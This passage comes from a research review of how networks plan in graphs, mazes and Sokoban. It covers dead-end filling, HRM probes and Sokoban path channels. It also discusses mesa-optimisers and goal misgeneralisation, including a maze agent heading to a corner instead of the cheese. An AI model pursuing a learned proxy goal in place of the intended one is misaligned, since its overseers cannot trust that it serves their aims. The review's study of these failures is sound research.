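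The networks had also memorised the larger graph and could list a node's neighbours given only its name. Early in training on a ten-node graph, they could already find routes through the whole graph but still used connections that were missing from the part they had been given. These traces come from individual examples, and the researchers' overall scores measure how many of the traced tokens were relevant, not the effect of changing them.

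Memorisation of this kind could matter in mazes, because every maze of a given size is part of the same full grid. A network could learn which cells are neighbours in that grid and then move between two of them even where the maze has a wall. That may be one reason hallway and jirpy produced paths through walls.

### From graphs to mazes

Transformers can learn real search on graphs, but only over a limited distance and with suitable training. The evidence is strongest for backward chaining in trees, where interventions confirmed the individual steps. None of the graph studies shows that transformers trained on mazes use the same algorithm, and mazes differ from most of these graphs in an important way.

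Maze passages work in both directions. In the tree version of the example, (1,1) has one parent, so the way back from the target is clear. In the maze, (1,1) has three neighbours, and the list of connections does not show which one leads towards the start, so backward chaining would have to follow several branches at once. With merging, the target would eventually appear in the sets of both branches, because (2,2) leads to the target by way of the fork. To tell the branches apart, a maze network would also have to store distances or exclude routes that pass through the current cell.

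The maze transformers Stan and Terry each have six layers, so a single backward chain would cover about five steps, while merging partial paths could cover up to 32. Mazes of the sizes they trained on can have wrong branches longer than five steps, yet both networks solved more than 94% of their test mazes. They may therefore merge partial paths, use distances or rely on heuristics. Researchers could narrow down the possibilities by sorting the networks' errors by lookahead instead of by grid size or route length. A sharp drop in accuracy just after five steps of lookahead would suggest a single chain.

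Mazes provide limited direct evidence. In tree-shaped mazes, the transformers described earlier seem to mark the steps of a route in order, starting nearest the reward, which resembles backward chaining. *TACIT* (2026), by contrast, studies a transformer that produces a picture of the solution over a series of time steps. In all 20 mazes examined, the beginning, middle and end of the route appeared at the same time step, and the paper concludes that the network does not build the route sequentially. However, the network runs through all eight of its layers at each time step, so it could trace the route from layer to layer before any of it appears in the picture.

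## What algorithms do recurrent networks use on mazes?

Unlike Stan and Terry, which always have six layers, a recurrent network can run for longer on a larger maze. Many recurrent maze solvers are convolutional, meaning that each layer computes a new vector for every pixel of a picture from the vectors in a small window around it, so information travels only a few pixels on each pass through the repeated block. In outline:

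state after pass j = T(state after pass j − 1, maze)

answer = P(state after the last pass)

T is the repeated block, and P is a final stage that colors the route white and everything else black. T receives the maze image again on every pass, so the image stays available throughout the computation. The weights are the same at every pixel and on every pass, so the formula does not depend on the size of the maze.

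*Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) trained recurrent networks on small mazes with 20 passes, equivalent to a depth of 84 layers. The networks solved about half of a set of larger mazes, and more when they ran for longer. Feed-forward networks of the same depth did worse.

Bansal and colleagues improved on this in 2022 with DT-Net, a network with 0.78 million parameters trained on 50,000 mazes of 9×9 pixels, or 5×5 cells. During training, the network ran for a random number of passes, and the researchers then scored it after a further random number. It therefore had to make progress from any intermediate state, without relying on a fixed schedule. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* tested DT-Net on 100 mazes of each size up to 99×99 pixels, the largest of which have 100 times as many cells as the training mazes. DT-Net solved all of them with 3,000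 passes.

### Dead-end filling

One algorithm that would produce this result is dead-end deletion, which researchers usually call dead-end filling. It solves the 3×3 example in one pass, by closing (2,1) and (2,2), but the repetition matters more if we move the target to (0,2):

| Pass | Cells closed | Cells still open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2,0), (2,1), (2,2) | 6 |
| 2 | (1,0) | 5 |
| 3 | (1,1) | 4 |
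| 4 | (1,2) | 3: (0,0), (0,1), (0,2) |

Closing (2,0) turns (1,0) into a dead end, closing (1,0) does the same to (1,1), and so on back to the route. Whether a cell closes depends only on which of its neighbours are open, so the rule can be applied to every cell at the same time. The number of passes depends on the length of the longest dead-end branch, which is four cells here, and not on the number of branches. This suits a convolutional network, which can learn the rule from small mazes and apply it more times on large ones.

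Plots of a network's activity can suggest such a rule. In *NeuralSolver* (2024), a recurrent network solves mazes of up to 61×61, and the plots show where its stored state is still changing after each pass. The network appears to work on all the dead ends in parallel until only the route is left, but the plots don't show what rule it uses to update its state.

DT-Net's mistakes are better evidence of its algorithm, because they match a recognisable failure of dead-end filling. Dead-end filling cannot close any cell on a loop, so it paints both ways around the loop white, and DT-Net does too.

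To measure this, the researchers wrote an ordinary dead-end-filling program and compared its output with DT-Net's on about 143,000 mazes with different sizes and numbers of loops. The two agreed on 98.8% of the mazes, and when the program failed, DT-Net usually produced the same wrong picture. A network that ran breadth-first search would not be expected to make these errors. The comparison covers only final answers. The case for dead-end filling would be stronger if DT-Net's intermediate states also matched the program's pass by pass, and the paper cites earlier work by Schwarzschild and colleagues as some evidence that they do.

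### What larger mazes do not test

The same study tested DT-Net alongside PI-Net, an implicit network of the same size. Instead of running for a set number of passes, an implicit network looks for a fixed point, a state that the repeated block leaves unchanged, and computes its answer from that. Both networks had trained only on loop-free mazes that start in a dead end. The researchers changed one property at a time:

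| Test mazes | DT-Net | PI-Net |
|---|---|---|
| 9×9, as in training | 100% | 100% |
| Larger, up to 99×99 | 100% | Nearly perfect at smaller sizes, declining beyond 59×59 |
| 9×9, start can have several exits | 72% | 94% |
| With loops | Drops rapidly as loops increase | Almost the same as DT-Net |

Dead-end filling explains why the network fails on mazes with loops and why running DT-Net for more than 30 passes did not help on them. The algorithm stops once it has closed every dead end.

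Dead-end filling does not explain the failures with new starting points. It never closes the start, so the number of exits there doesn't matter. If the route in the example began at (1,1), which has three exits, the program would still find the way to (2,0). DT-Net got 28% of such mazes wrong, and both networks did worse the more exits the start had. The researchers found no pattern in the errors. Some answers were wrong by a pixel or two, and others lacked large parts of the route. They conclude that DT-Net has learned dead-end filling only approximately.

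These results show that a test on larger mazes establishes little by itself. A small window of a 99×99 maze looks like a small window of a 9×9 maze, so a larger maze mainly tests whether the network can keep applying its rule without errors building up. A start with three exits, in contrast, is a local pattern that never occurred in training. The share of failures stayed roughly constant as the mazes grew, which fits this interpretation.

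The researchers also suggest that the failures on loops are an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a network learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. In DT-Net's training data, finding the shortest route and removing the dead ends gave the same result.

### Training on mazes with loops

One remedy is to train on mazes with loops. The researchers trained new networks on 9×9 mazes, opening each remaining wall with a probability between 0 and 0.99. They compared DT-Net with IT-Net, a simpler implicit network, and FF-Net, a 30-layer feed-forward network with about ten times as many weights as IT-Net.

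Adding loops to a small share of the training mazes considerably raised accuracy across the whole range of test mazes, especially for DT-Net. A 5×5 grid has 16 inner walls that can be opened, so opening each with probability 0.01 creates a loop in only about 15% of the training mazes. The researchers suggest that DT-Net may have switched to a different kind of algorithm.

If so, it learned that algorithm less well. As the training mazes gained loops, overall accuracy rose, but the networks generalized less well to larger mazes. Their outputs also became less consistent, and the researchers could not match them to any known algorithm. One possible reason is that dead-end filling needs only a yes-or-no label for each cell, while finding the shortest route through a maze with loops also requires comparing the lengths of different paths. In a large maze, these lengths can be greater than any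 in the training data.

DT-Net and IT-Net did about equally well overall, so the training data mattered more than the architecture. When trained on mazes without loops, DT-Net solved larger mazes perfectly, while IT-Net did better than the others on mazes with loops. In one of the study's examples, IT-Net found a route that differed from the stored solution but was just as long. In another, it found a valid route of length 11 where the shortest was 8.

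### Right answers from a state that keeps changing

Researchers had often attributed success on larger mazes to the network converging to a fixed point that contains the solution. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* tested this by following the networks' states from pass 3,001 to 3,400 on 100 mazes of each size. PI-Net always converged to a fixed point. DT-Net usually alternated between two states, as it did on 79 of the 9×9 mazes and all 100 of the 39×39 mazes. On a few others, its states moved around two separate loops.

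The continued changes in DT-Net's state had no visible effect on accuracy. DT-Net solved all these mazes, while PI-Net reached a fixed point even on large mazes that it got wrong. Many different states can produce the same picture, so the answer can stay the same while the state changes. The common time-saving rule of stopping once the state no longer changes would never stop DT-Net on most mazes. The continued changes also mean that DT-Net's state contains more than a list of open and closed cells, because that list stays the same once dead-end filling has finished.

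### Two states for every square

Convolution moves information across a maze step by step, but attention lets any square receive information from any other within one layer. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies attention layers repeatedly. It has 27 million parameters and solves 30×30 mazes in which walls fill whole squares. Each of the 900 squares is a token, and the network labels all of them at once instead of writing a path one square at a time.

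HRM stores two vectors for every square, which together make up a low-level state and a high-level state. A separate four-layer transformer updates each state:

low ← f_L(low, high + maze)

high ← f_H(high, low)

Each step of the model consists of two low-level updates and one high-level update, repeated twice. A full run has 16 steps, or 384 layers of computation, and the answer comes from the high-level state. The names suggest that the high-level state holds a plan and the low-level state fills in the details.

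To test this, Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, intervened on the published HRM. They counted a path as valid if it connected the start to the goal without branching or crossing a wall, even if it was not the shortest. The share of valid paths rose from 24.7% at the first step to 88.7% at the second, then levelled off at about 93%. The table shows how much their interventions changed this share, in percentage points.

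| Intervention | High-level state | Low-level state |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero at every step | −32.5 | −8.5 |
| Set to zero at one step | −38.5 at the last step, much less before | −4.5 at most |
| Replace at one step with the state from another maze | −26 at the last step, little before | −43 to −56 |

About 61% of the paths were valid even when the high-level state was set to zero at every step. Each low-level update receives the maze again, so the network can apparently rebuild much of the lost information. Replacing the high-level state with one from another maze does more harm than setting it to zero because it supplies false information. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the low-level state carries the unfinished route and that the high-level state matters most when the network produces its answer. In Sudoku they found the reverse, with the developing solution in the high-level state,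 so the names "high-level" and "low-level" do not correspond to fixed roles.

The result of the replacement experiment has another possible explanation. The low-level state also contains the walls, which a linear probe can read perfectly. Replacing it with the state from another maze therefore gives the network conflicting walls as well as a different route, and either could ruin the path. Researchers could separate these effects by using two mazes with identical walls but different goals and checking whether the network outputs the other maze's route.

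Accuracy per square would have hidden most of these effects. Setting either state to zero throughout changed per-square accuracy by less than one point, because most squares only have to be copied from the input. *Continuous Memory Machines* (2026) reports a similar gap between per-move and whole-maze accuracy in a recurrent network that reads 39×39 mazes as images and produces a list of moves after each of 50 internal steps. The network gets 96.3% of moves right but only 61.6% of whole mazes, since one wrong move makes the whole route wrong. An earlier design, the Continuous Thought Machine, solved 37.4% of mazes. Results varied between training runs, and the best run of the new network solved 90.7%.

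### Facts that probes can read

Rodrigues and Kang trained linear probes on both of HRM's states, and many of the probes were about 90% accurate or better. A probe on the high-level state predicted whether the network's path was valid with 84.6% accuracy at the first step and 95.7% at the last. Much of this apparent improvement comes from the change in how many paths are valid. About 75% of the paths are invalid at the first step, but about 93% are valid by the last, so always guessing "valid" at that point would do nearly as well as the probe.

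The probes could also identify dead ends from the high-level state with 96.6% accuracy, but there is no sign of a stable "dead end" direction in that state that an algorithm could rely on. When the researchers trained such probes from five different seeds, the directions for dead ends were almost unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.02 on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity for walls was 0.79. The probes' accuracy on dead ends therefore may not mean that HRM fills them in as DT-Net does.

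The researchers then removed the directions that the probes had found. This had little effect, about the same as removing random directions. The probes could decode the information, but the directions they found had no special importance for the answer. HRM may still use the facts, because each activation vector has 512 dimensions and could store the same fact along several of them.

Sparse autoencoders did not isolate the mechanism either. Removing the 50 most active features reduced the share of valid paths by 2.99 points, while removing 50 random ones reduced it by 3.35, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Rodrigues and Kang infer that the computation is spread widely across the state, but the result may also reflect how they chose the features. In Stan and Terry, researchers used decision trees to find the features for one connection, and changing those features could reroute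 the path. Ranking features by activity is not designed to find such specific features, so HRM might still have features for individual walls or squares.

### Reasoning or guessing?

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, argue that HRM guesses until it finds a stable state, which may be the wrong one, rather than working its way towards a solution. Their evidence comes mainly from Sudoku, where the error often stays level for many steps and then suddenly drops to zero.

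Their results on mazes fit this description less well. When HRM solved a maze, it nearly always did so in the first few steps, without a long plateau. False stable states caused only a minority of the failures. The main problem was that the network did not stay at a solution after reaching it.

Ren and Liu also combined several attempts at each maze by majority vote. A single HRM found the exact solution to 74.5% of mazes. Voting among ten versions saved at different points in the second half of training raised this to 92.1%. Adding a second attempt with the start and goal swapped raised the single model's score to 76.7%, and both methods together reached 93.3%. Voting among versions helps only if they fail on different mazes, so most failures come from the particular version rather than from the architecture. This is compatible with guessing, but voting also improves many networks that nobody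 would describe as guessing. Since swapping the endpoints helped slightly, HRM evidently solves some mazes in one direction but not the other, whereas breadth-first search would find an equally short route from either end.

When Rodrigues and Kang froze the high-level state from step 4 onwards, the share of valid paths rose by only 0.7 points. If instability causes most failures, stopping the updates early should have prevented many more of them. The two results may still be compatible, because Rodrigues and Kang let the other state keep changing and counted any valid path, while Ren and Liu required an exact match. A network could drift from the shortest route to a slightly longer one and fail only the stricter test. Freezing both states at once and counting exact matches would settle the question.

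### How far information travels

Attention lets HRM connect distant squares directly, but these direct connections may not be necessary. *One Model, Two Roles* (Shen, Su and Kyrillidis, 2026) studied this in AIR, a relative of HRM that uses a single transformer for both updates and has about half as many parameters. The only built-in difference between the two kinds of update is that the low-level updates receive the maze. Even so, the high-level state always decoded to a complete candidate solution, while the low-level state left some squares undecided and sometimes marked several squares as the start or the goal.

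The low-level updates attended more to nearby squares than the high-level ones did. To test whether this mattered, the researchers restricted attention in the trained networks without retraining them:

| Restriction | Mazes solved exactly |
|---|---|
| None | 71.0% |
| Low-level updates attend only to the surrounding 5×5 squares | 1.6% |
| Low-level updates attend only outside those squares | 0.0% |
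| High-level updates attend only to the surrounding 5×5 squares | 55.4% |
| High-level updates attend only outside those squares | 68.5% |

The low-level updates need both near and distant squares. In principle, nearby squares would be enough for dead-end filling, because a 5×5 window lets information move two squares per layer and therefore eight per update, or 512 over the 64 low-level updates of a full run. But the trained networks must depend on longer connections, although some of the damage may come from activations unlike any in training. The table may also understate the importance of the high-level updates, because the researchers left the last one in each cycle unrestricted and so altered only half of them, but all of the low-level updates.

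*Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (Miyanishi and Morimura, 2026) found that the high-level state was at least as local as the low-level state, which contradicts the idea that the low-level state handles local details and the high-level state handles the whole route. Miyanishi and Morimura added noise to the vector for one square on the route and measured the share of the resulting change that stayed within one step of that square along the route. If the change were spread evenly over the route, this share would be about 0.026. Within a cycle, it was 0.373 for HRM's high-level state. In the Tiny Recursive Model, another relative with a single shared network, it was 0.580 for the high-level state and 0.032 for the low-level state.

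The changes spread in later cycles. In the Tiny Recursive Model, the score for the high-level state fell to 0.039 from one cycle to the next, close to an even spread. An update can write mostly local information and still influence the whole route once the network has repeated it. The two studies are compatible, since attention shows where an update gets its information and added noise shows where a change ends up. The ranking also depends on the method. When Miyanishi and Morimura calculated the effect of extremely small changes, HRM's low-level update was the more local of the two, with 0.331 of the effect staying at the same square compared with 0.225.

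None of this work identifies HRM's algorithm on mazes as closely as the comparison with dead-end filling did for DT-Net. Researchers could try the same approach on HRM by building 30×30 mazes on which dead-end filling, breadth-first search and a preference for the goal's direction give different answers, then seeing which errors HRM reproduces. They could also edit HRM's state at a single square and check whether the route changes, as others have done with a recurrent network that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban.

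## How does a network trained by reward plan in Sokoban?

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can push a box by walking into it but cannot pull it, so a box in a corner stays there. Unlike a wrong turn in a maze, one wrong push can make the level impossible to finish, so researchers often use Sokoban to study planning.

The levels in the studies below are 10×10 grids with walls around the edge, four boxes and four targets. The network learns by reinforcement learning. It tries moves without being shown the correct ones, and training makes those that led to high rewards more likely. The network that researchers have examined most closely gains 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing a level, and loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. The training is "model-free",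 so the network has no built-in game simulator or search procedure.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, introduced the design, called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM or DRC. The DRC(3,3) version has three recurrent convolutional layers and runs through all of them three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of computation. Each layer stores 32 channels, each a grid with one number for every square of the level. The network keeps these 96 grids from one move to the next, which allows a plan to develop over several moves. It has about 1.29 million parameters, far fewer than the maze transformers Stan and Terry.

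### Signs of a plan

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set, and the next-best design failed four times as often. They also gave trained DRC networks up to ten extra steps at the start of a level, during which nothing moved. The networks then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, defined as those a weaker network had failed ten times. A simpler recurrent network whose memory was not arranged as a grid did not improve with extra steps. A network that plans should benefit from extra time, but so might one that uses the time to recognise more complicated patterns in the level.

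In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) looked for the network's plan by training linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the network would next push a box off it. The probes correctly predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

They also found that the agent often walks in a loop at the start of a level and returns to the same square without touching a box. This "pacing" incurs a penalty of 0.1 points per step, but it gives the network more passes in which to compute. Giving the network six extra steps to compute at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. The researchers then trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more often these networks stood still, but the total number of steps they spent pacing or standing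 still hardly changed. Training had apparently taught the network to use these steps to get more time to compute.

The measurements of the plan during pacing are a little less convincing. The probe's predictions improved by 0.96 points per step during loops and by 0.60 at comparable moments in other games. But the plans were worse when the loops began (51 points against 68), so they had more room to improve.

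In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own DRC(3,3) and plotted the plan after every pass. In their examples, several routes grow at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and the network sometimes replaces a blocked route with a longer one. They compare this to a bidirectional search, which starts from both ends and stops when the two parts meet. The transformers trained on trees, by contrast, work mainly backwards from the goal.

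To test whether the network follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a longer route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a longer route. They edited the activations to mark the short route as unused and to start the agent or the box along the longer one. When they edited the last layer, the agent walked the longer route in 98.8% of the walking levels and pushed the box along the longer route in 80.6% of the pushing levels. With random edits of the same size, it did so in 27.8% and 4.1% of them. The plan therefore controls the moves, but the edits supplied part of the plan, so this experiment does not show how the network makes one.

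### Channels that store future moves

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) found that they could read the plan without a probe. They examined all 96 channels of the network from the 2024 study, and many correspond to a single direction. If a box-right channel is active at a square, the network will later push a box right from that square.

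| Group | Channels | What the activity corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The direction in which a box will leave a square |
| Agent movement | 10 | The direction in which the agent will leave a square |
| Combined paths | 29 | Future moves in two or more directions |
| Next move | 8 | The agent's next move only |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | No pattern that the researchers could identify |

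The first three groups contain 59 channels, which the researchers call path channels. Some are short-term and accurately predict moves up to about ten steps ahead, while others are long-term. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first box has gone by, and the push then appears in a short-term channel.

Once the researchers knew which channels held the plan, they could read the weights between them to see how the plan develops. In a convolutional network, these weights form kernels, small grids of numbers that determine how activity at one square affects the squares around it.

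### A box with two equally short routes

The following level has one box (B), one target (T) and an inner wall (#). Outer walls surround the level, and squares are named by row and column.

```
     0 1 2 3
  0  . . . .
  1  . B . .
  2  . . # .
  3  . . . T
```

Two routes take the box to the target in four pushes: down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice. The description below is idealised. In the real network, several channels represent each direction, some use negative numbers for planned pushes, and many are offset from the level by a square or two.

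First, kernels that read the picture create short starting segments. Next to the box, they activate the box-down and box-right channels at (1,1). Next to the target, they activate the channels for the pushes that could come last, right from (3,2) and down from (2,3).

Plan-extension kernels then lengthen these segments. A forward kernel carries the box-down activity from (1,1) to (2,1), because a box that has moved down one square can usually move down again. A backward kernel carries the box-right activity from (3,2) to (3,1), the square from which the box would have had to come. Other kernels make turns by copying activity from one direction's channel into another's. Their weights are smaller, so a route tends to continue straight until something stops it. When the segments have met, the channels contain both routes:

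| Route | Box-down active at | Box-right active at |
|---|---|---|
| Down first | (1,1), (2,1) | (3,1), (3,2) |
| Right first | (1,3), (2,3) | (1,1), (1,2) |

A kernel moves activity by only one square, but the network applies its layers nine times per move. In one large level, the segments were seven to ten squares long by the first move. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the kernels as part of a transition model (a model of how each action changes the game) because the kernels encode where a box ends up after a push.

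The network can cancel path extensions that run into walls. If the down-first route turned right too early, at (2,1), the box would hit the wall at (2,2). The network assigns negative values to walls in its path channels, and the kernels that spread positive activity also spread negative activity, so the negative value at (2,2) travels back to (2,1) and cancels the planned turn. The same process can undo a much longer mistake. In a 20×20 level, a segment growing backwards from the target passed a junction, turned a corner and ran into a wall. The negative value spread back along the segment and weakened it at the junction. Another branch then grew from the junction and met the segment coming from the box.

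The researchers tested this explanation by making the negative values near that wall positive. The planned route then went straight through the wall. They repeated the change in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan was about to lose more than half its activity next to a negative square. The change prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels, but only 48.9% in short-term channels. They attribute the lower rate to negative values in short-term channels having other functions, including the competition between routes.

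That competition determines which of the two routes in the example the network keeps. Both are complete, but the box must leave (1,1) by moving either down or right. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions are linked by negative connections, so each reduces the other's activity. Suppose that box-down starts at 0.6 and box-right at 0.5, and that every pass subtracts from each channel half of the other's activity. The values are 0.35 and 0.2 after one pass, and 0.25 and 0.025 after two, so box-down is now ten times as active as box-right. In the real network, each channel also reinforces itself, which keeps the stronger one from fading.

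Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes, one starting down and the other right. Both were active at first, but within two moves the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When the researchers set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active, so the network settles on a single plan through competition between these channels.

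The network still has to turn the box's route into steps for the agent. The agent has to stand above a box to push it down, so one kernel copies activity from a box-down channel to an agent-down channel one square higher. The agent-movement channels also extend routes that lead the agent to the box. The next-move channels then extract the direction at the agent's current square and spread it over the whole grid, where the final layer reads it. After each move, the new picture erases the step the agent has just taken.

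### How much of the network this explains

To measure how much the network depends on these channels, the researchers erased the values that selected channels had stored from the previous move and let the network recompute them from the current picture. The network could still react to the level but could not carry a plan forward in those channels.

| Channels that lost their stored state | Drop in solve rate |
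|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The second row is the fairest comparison with the third because both involve the same number of channels. The comparison shows that the path channels hold most of the memory the network needs on medium-difficulty levels. The test is weaker evidence of how much the other channels matter in general. For example, the network needs the next-move channels to act, but it can recompute the next move at each step, so erasing their earlier values should do little harm.

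The researchers also changed activations in 10,000 situations to make the agent move in a different direction. They compared their success rates with those of the probes from the 2024 study:

| Activity changed | Using channels | Using probes |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% | 20.7% |
| Next move, at the agent's square | 98.9% | – |
| Next move, across the grid | 99.7% | – |

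For box movement, the advantage over the probes is within the margin of error. The scores also count a test as successful if any alternative direction worked. When the 2024 study counted each direction separately, the box probe succeeded in only 49.3% of tests. Some failures occurred because the network avoided pushes that would have left a box stuck. The agent-movement channels score lower because they affect the agent's move only when it is not pushing a box, and the researchers did not exclude moments when it was. The scores near 100% are the least surprising, since those channels feed almost directly into the choice of move.

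Taufeeque and colleagues analysed one network by hand. They then used an automatic method to label the channels of four others, trained from different random seeds, based on how well each channel predicted future moves. All four had plan-extension kernels and the same pattern of competition between directions, so these mechanisms are not specific to one training run.

The most demanding test was to use the explanation to repair a failure. The network trained only on 10×10 levels, and its final layer accepts no other size. The 2024 study replaced that layer with a small probe that reads the next move from the last recurrent layer, so the rest of the network could play on larger grids. It solved zigzag corridors on grids up to 15×15 but failed on grids of 16×16 or larger, however much extra time it had. According to the later study, activity weakens slightly each time a kernel passes it on,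 so in large levels a route fades after 10 to 15 squares.

If so, stronger kernels should produce longer routes. When the researchers multiplied the recurrent weights by 1.2, the network solved zigzags of up to 25×25. With strengthened weights, it also solved a 40×40 version of the level with the misleading junction, which has 16 times the area of a training level. The paper's main text gives the factor for this level as 1.4, but an appendix reports that 1.2 solved it and 1.4 left the agent looping. Whichever factor is correct, strengthening the kernels had the predicted effect. The researchers chose these levels to expose this weakness, so the result does not mean that stronger kernels improve the network's play in general.

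The explanation is incomplete. The network sometimes saves steps by moving one box part of the way, switching to another and then coming back, but the researchers do not know what triggers the switch. Moving the agent by one square or changing the shape of an obstacle can alter the plan for no apparent reason. The kernels are also messier than the idealised version. Many of those connecting box-down channels show the expected pattern, but most show it shifted, with extra squares or not at all.

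The 21 unlabelled channels are another gap. They also seem to contain some information about the network's future moves, in a form that nobody has worked out. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activity from the objects on the board, with and without the network's future moves. For the unlabelled channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.40 with the real activity when future moves were included and 0.16 when they weren't. For box-movement channels, the two figures were 0.66 and 0.21. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the unlabelled channels as not very useful, which fits the small effect of erasing the non-path channels.

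### Is the network a mesa-optimiser?

The researchers, most of them at the research organisation FAR.AI, make the broader claim that the network is a mesa-optimiser. The term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. Training is an optimiser in this sense, because it searches for weights that earn a high reward. A mesa-optimiser is a trained network that is itself an optimiser.

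Whether a system counts as planning depends on the procedure inside it, so evidence from the weights is relevant. Good results are not enough. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer searched for a way to do so.

Hubinger and colleagues worried that the objective inside such a network might differ from the one used in training. Their example is an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. It could learn to look for doors or for red things, and nobody could tell which until it met a blue door.

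FAR.AI researchers called the Sokoban network a mesa-optimiser in *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post about the 2024 study, when most of their evidence was still behavioural. One reader asked how they knew that the network used its extra time to search rather than to extract more complicated features from the picture, as a deeper network without recurrence might. The study was more cautious. It reported, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans, evaluate them and select the best. A probe for the value of a plan had failed, and the benefit of extra time did not correlate with how much work a standard search algorithm needed on the same levels.

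In the later study, routes grow from both ends, blocked ones disappear, and two complete routes can exist side by side until one suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the network contains the parts of a search algorithm. In their account, the path channels hold candidate plans and the kernels predict the results of pushes. The strength of the activity serves as a plan's value, because it falls when a route is blocked and determines which route remains.

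They also argue that this value differs from the training reward. The reward penalises every step, but the path channels do not represent the length of a route. To show this, the researchers set up a level with routes of length 13 and 7 and started the network with both already drawn to within two squares of the target. The network chose the longer route, whose activity was stronger on reaching the target because its last part was straight. When the longer route was instead drawn to within three squares, the network chose the shorter one. In ordinary play the network usually finds short routes because they are completed first, so the difference from the reward is harmless.

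A sceptic can accept all of these results and still reject the label "mesa-optimiser", because its definition requires an explicitly represented objective. In this network, the same number marks a square as part of a plan and supposedly measures the plan's value. No separate component scores a finished route, and the competition compares directions at single squares instead of whole plans. The experiment with the two lengths can also support this view. A route won because its last squares happened to be straight, which looks more like a side effect of the kernels than an evaluation. In the 2026 conference slides for *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call what they found "sort of a value function", though they still present the network as a concrete example of a mesa-optimiser.

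It is also unclear where in the network the goal would be. Some of the kernels that start a route respond directly to the colour of target squares, so the preference for targets is partly built into fixed weights. Calling that an objective would extend the term to very simple systems. *A Recurrent CNN Finds Maze Paths by Filling Dead Ends*, a post about earlier work at FAR.AI, describes a dead-end filler as "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points in a maze. The post adds that this range of goals is too limited for the network to be of much use in studying more capable mesa-optimisers. The Sokoban network does considerably more, comparing alternative routes and abandoning those that fail, but its range of goals is hardly wider.

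The unlabelled channels might contain an evaluation of whole plans that the researchers have missed, which would strengthen the claim. They might also contain heuristics that choose between boxes without any search, which would weaken it, and the unexplained changes of plan suggest that something of this kind exists. Erasing the channels' stored state cannot rule out either possibility, because the network could recompute an evaluation or a heuristic at every move.

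There is strong evidence that the network builds and compares routes, at least for one box at a time, but much weaker evidence that it has an objective separate from its rules for building routes. Researchers could test for such an objective by making the network represent a target on an empty square, both in the object channels and in the signals that start routes. If the network then planned a route to that square, chose sensibly among the boxes that could reach it and found another route when a wall blocked the first, its goal would be harder to explain as a reaction to coloured pixels.

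## Can a goal be located and changed inside a maze-running agent?

An agent that always finds the reward in training may have learned to look for the reward itself, or for something that always accompanied it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used mazes to test which one an agent had learned. They rewarded an agent, shown as a mouse, for reaching a piece of cheese. The cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, so going to the cheese and going to the corner required the same moves. When they moved the cheese to random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the idea for such a task to Hubinger, who also co-wrote the paper on mesa-optimisers.

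This is goal misgeneralisation, which Langosco and colleagues define by two conditions. The agent must earn little reward in the new setting, and its paths must be more probable if it is pursuing some reward than if it is following an arbitrary rule. The second condition excludes agents that merely get stuck or wander.

When the cheese could appear in a larger region during training, the mouse more often found cheese outside that region. But it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

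In another version, the training goal was a yellow diagonal line at a random position. When the researchers then gave the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced this in 5×5 mazes without dead ends. It also reports that even an agent moving at random usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out, so reaching an object is weak evidence that an agent has a goal.

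### Cheese or corner?

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of one of the cheese networks, which has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. The network receives a picture of the maze and outputs probabilities for moving in each direction or standing still. In its training mazes, the cheese was somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares.

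The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner of a loop-free maze. The routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner usually start out the same and split at what the researchers call the decision square. In 5,239 mazes with a decision square and with cheese outside the training region, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so this network had not simply learned to go to the top-right corner.

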